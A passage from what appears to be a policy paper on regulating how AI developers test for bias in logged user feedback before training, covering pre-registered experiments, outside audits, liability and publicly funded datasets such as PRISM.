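Under this standard, a developer would have to run a small randomized experiment before adding a logged signal to training. At the prices used earlier, an experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point bias costs about $1,570, so even a small developer could afford to test a few questions.

A developer could evade the standard by repeating the check until it passes. A five-point bias has a 20 percent chance of being missed in one experiment, but a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being missed at least once in five. Regulators could prevent this by making developers register every check in advance, as medical researchers do with trials. They would also need a rule against splitting one signal into several small ones that each fall below the threshold for a check.

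A standard should require developers to measure the bias in their feedback data but not to eliminate it, since a biased log is sometimes the most accurate feedback a developer can afford. This would not correct a poor outcome measure, so a signal that rewarded flattery could still meet the standard.

#### Outside audit

An auditor with access to the logs could check some claims quite easily. If a company says it used a fair coin to assign 10,000 users to two versions, each version should have about 4,900 to 5,100 users 95% of the time. A split of 5,400 to 4,600 would be almost impossible by chance. The auditor could also check whether new and long-standing users were each split equally between the versions.

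It is harder to make sure that a company has handed over all relevant data. Shen and colleagues discuss a cryptographic method in which a developer commits to a dataset before training and later proves that it trained only on that data. This could reveal whether the developer swapped the dataset afterwards, but not whether its ratings were confounded. The method also needs more research before it is practical for large models.

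If developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors and charging developers a fee.

#### Liability for harm

Liability resembles the guarantees that Akerlof described, because the seller bears the loss if the product turns out badly. It also lets the developer choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, such as an experiment, more expert labels or a warning to users.

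Provenance records would make liability more effective because they would show what a company knew about a bias. To keep companies from avoiding that knowledge, lawmakers could treat a well-designed experiment as evidence of reasonable care if the company acted on the results.

#### Public experimental data

Governments or foundations could pay for experiments and publish the results. This would help most with general questions whose answers rivals could copy. It would also help small developers that have neither large logs nor enough users to run their own tests.

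A public dataset can include a wide range of people. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, along with ratings and information about each participant. A developer could use it to check whether a preference in its own log also appears among people who never chose its product.

Developers would not have to use public data, and any developer that trained on it could not then use it as a fair test. The answers would also go out of date as models improved, so the funder would have to pay for new rounds of collection.
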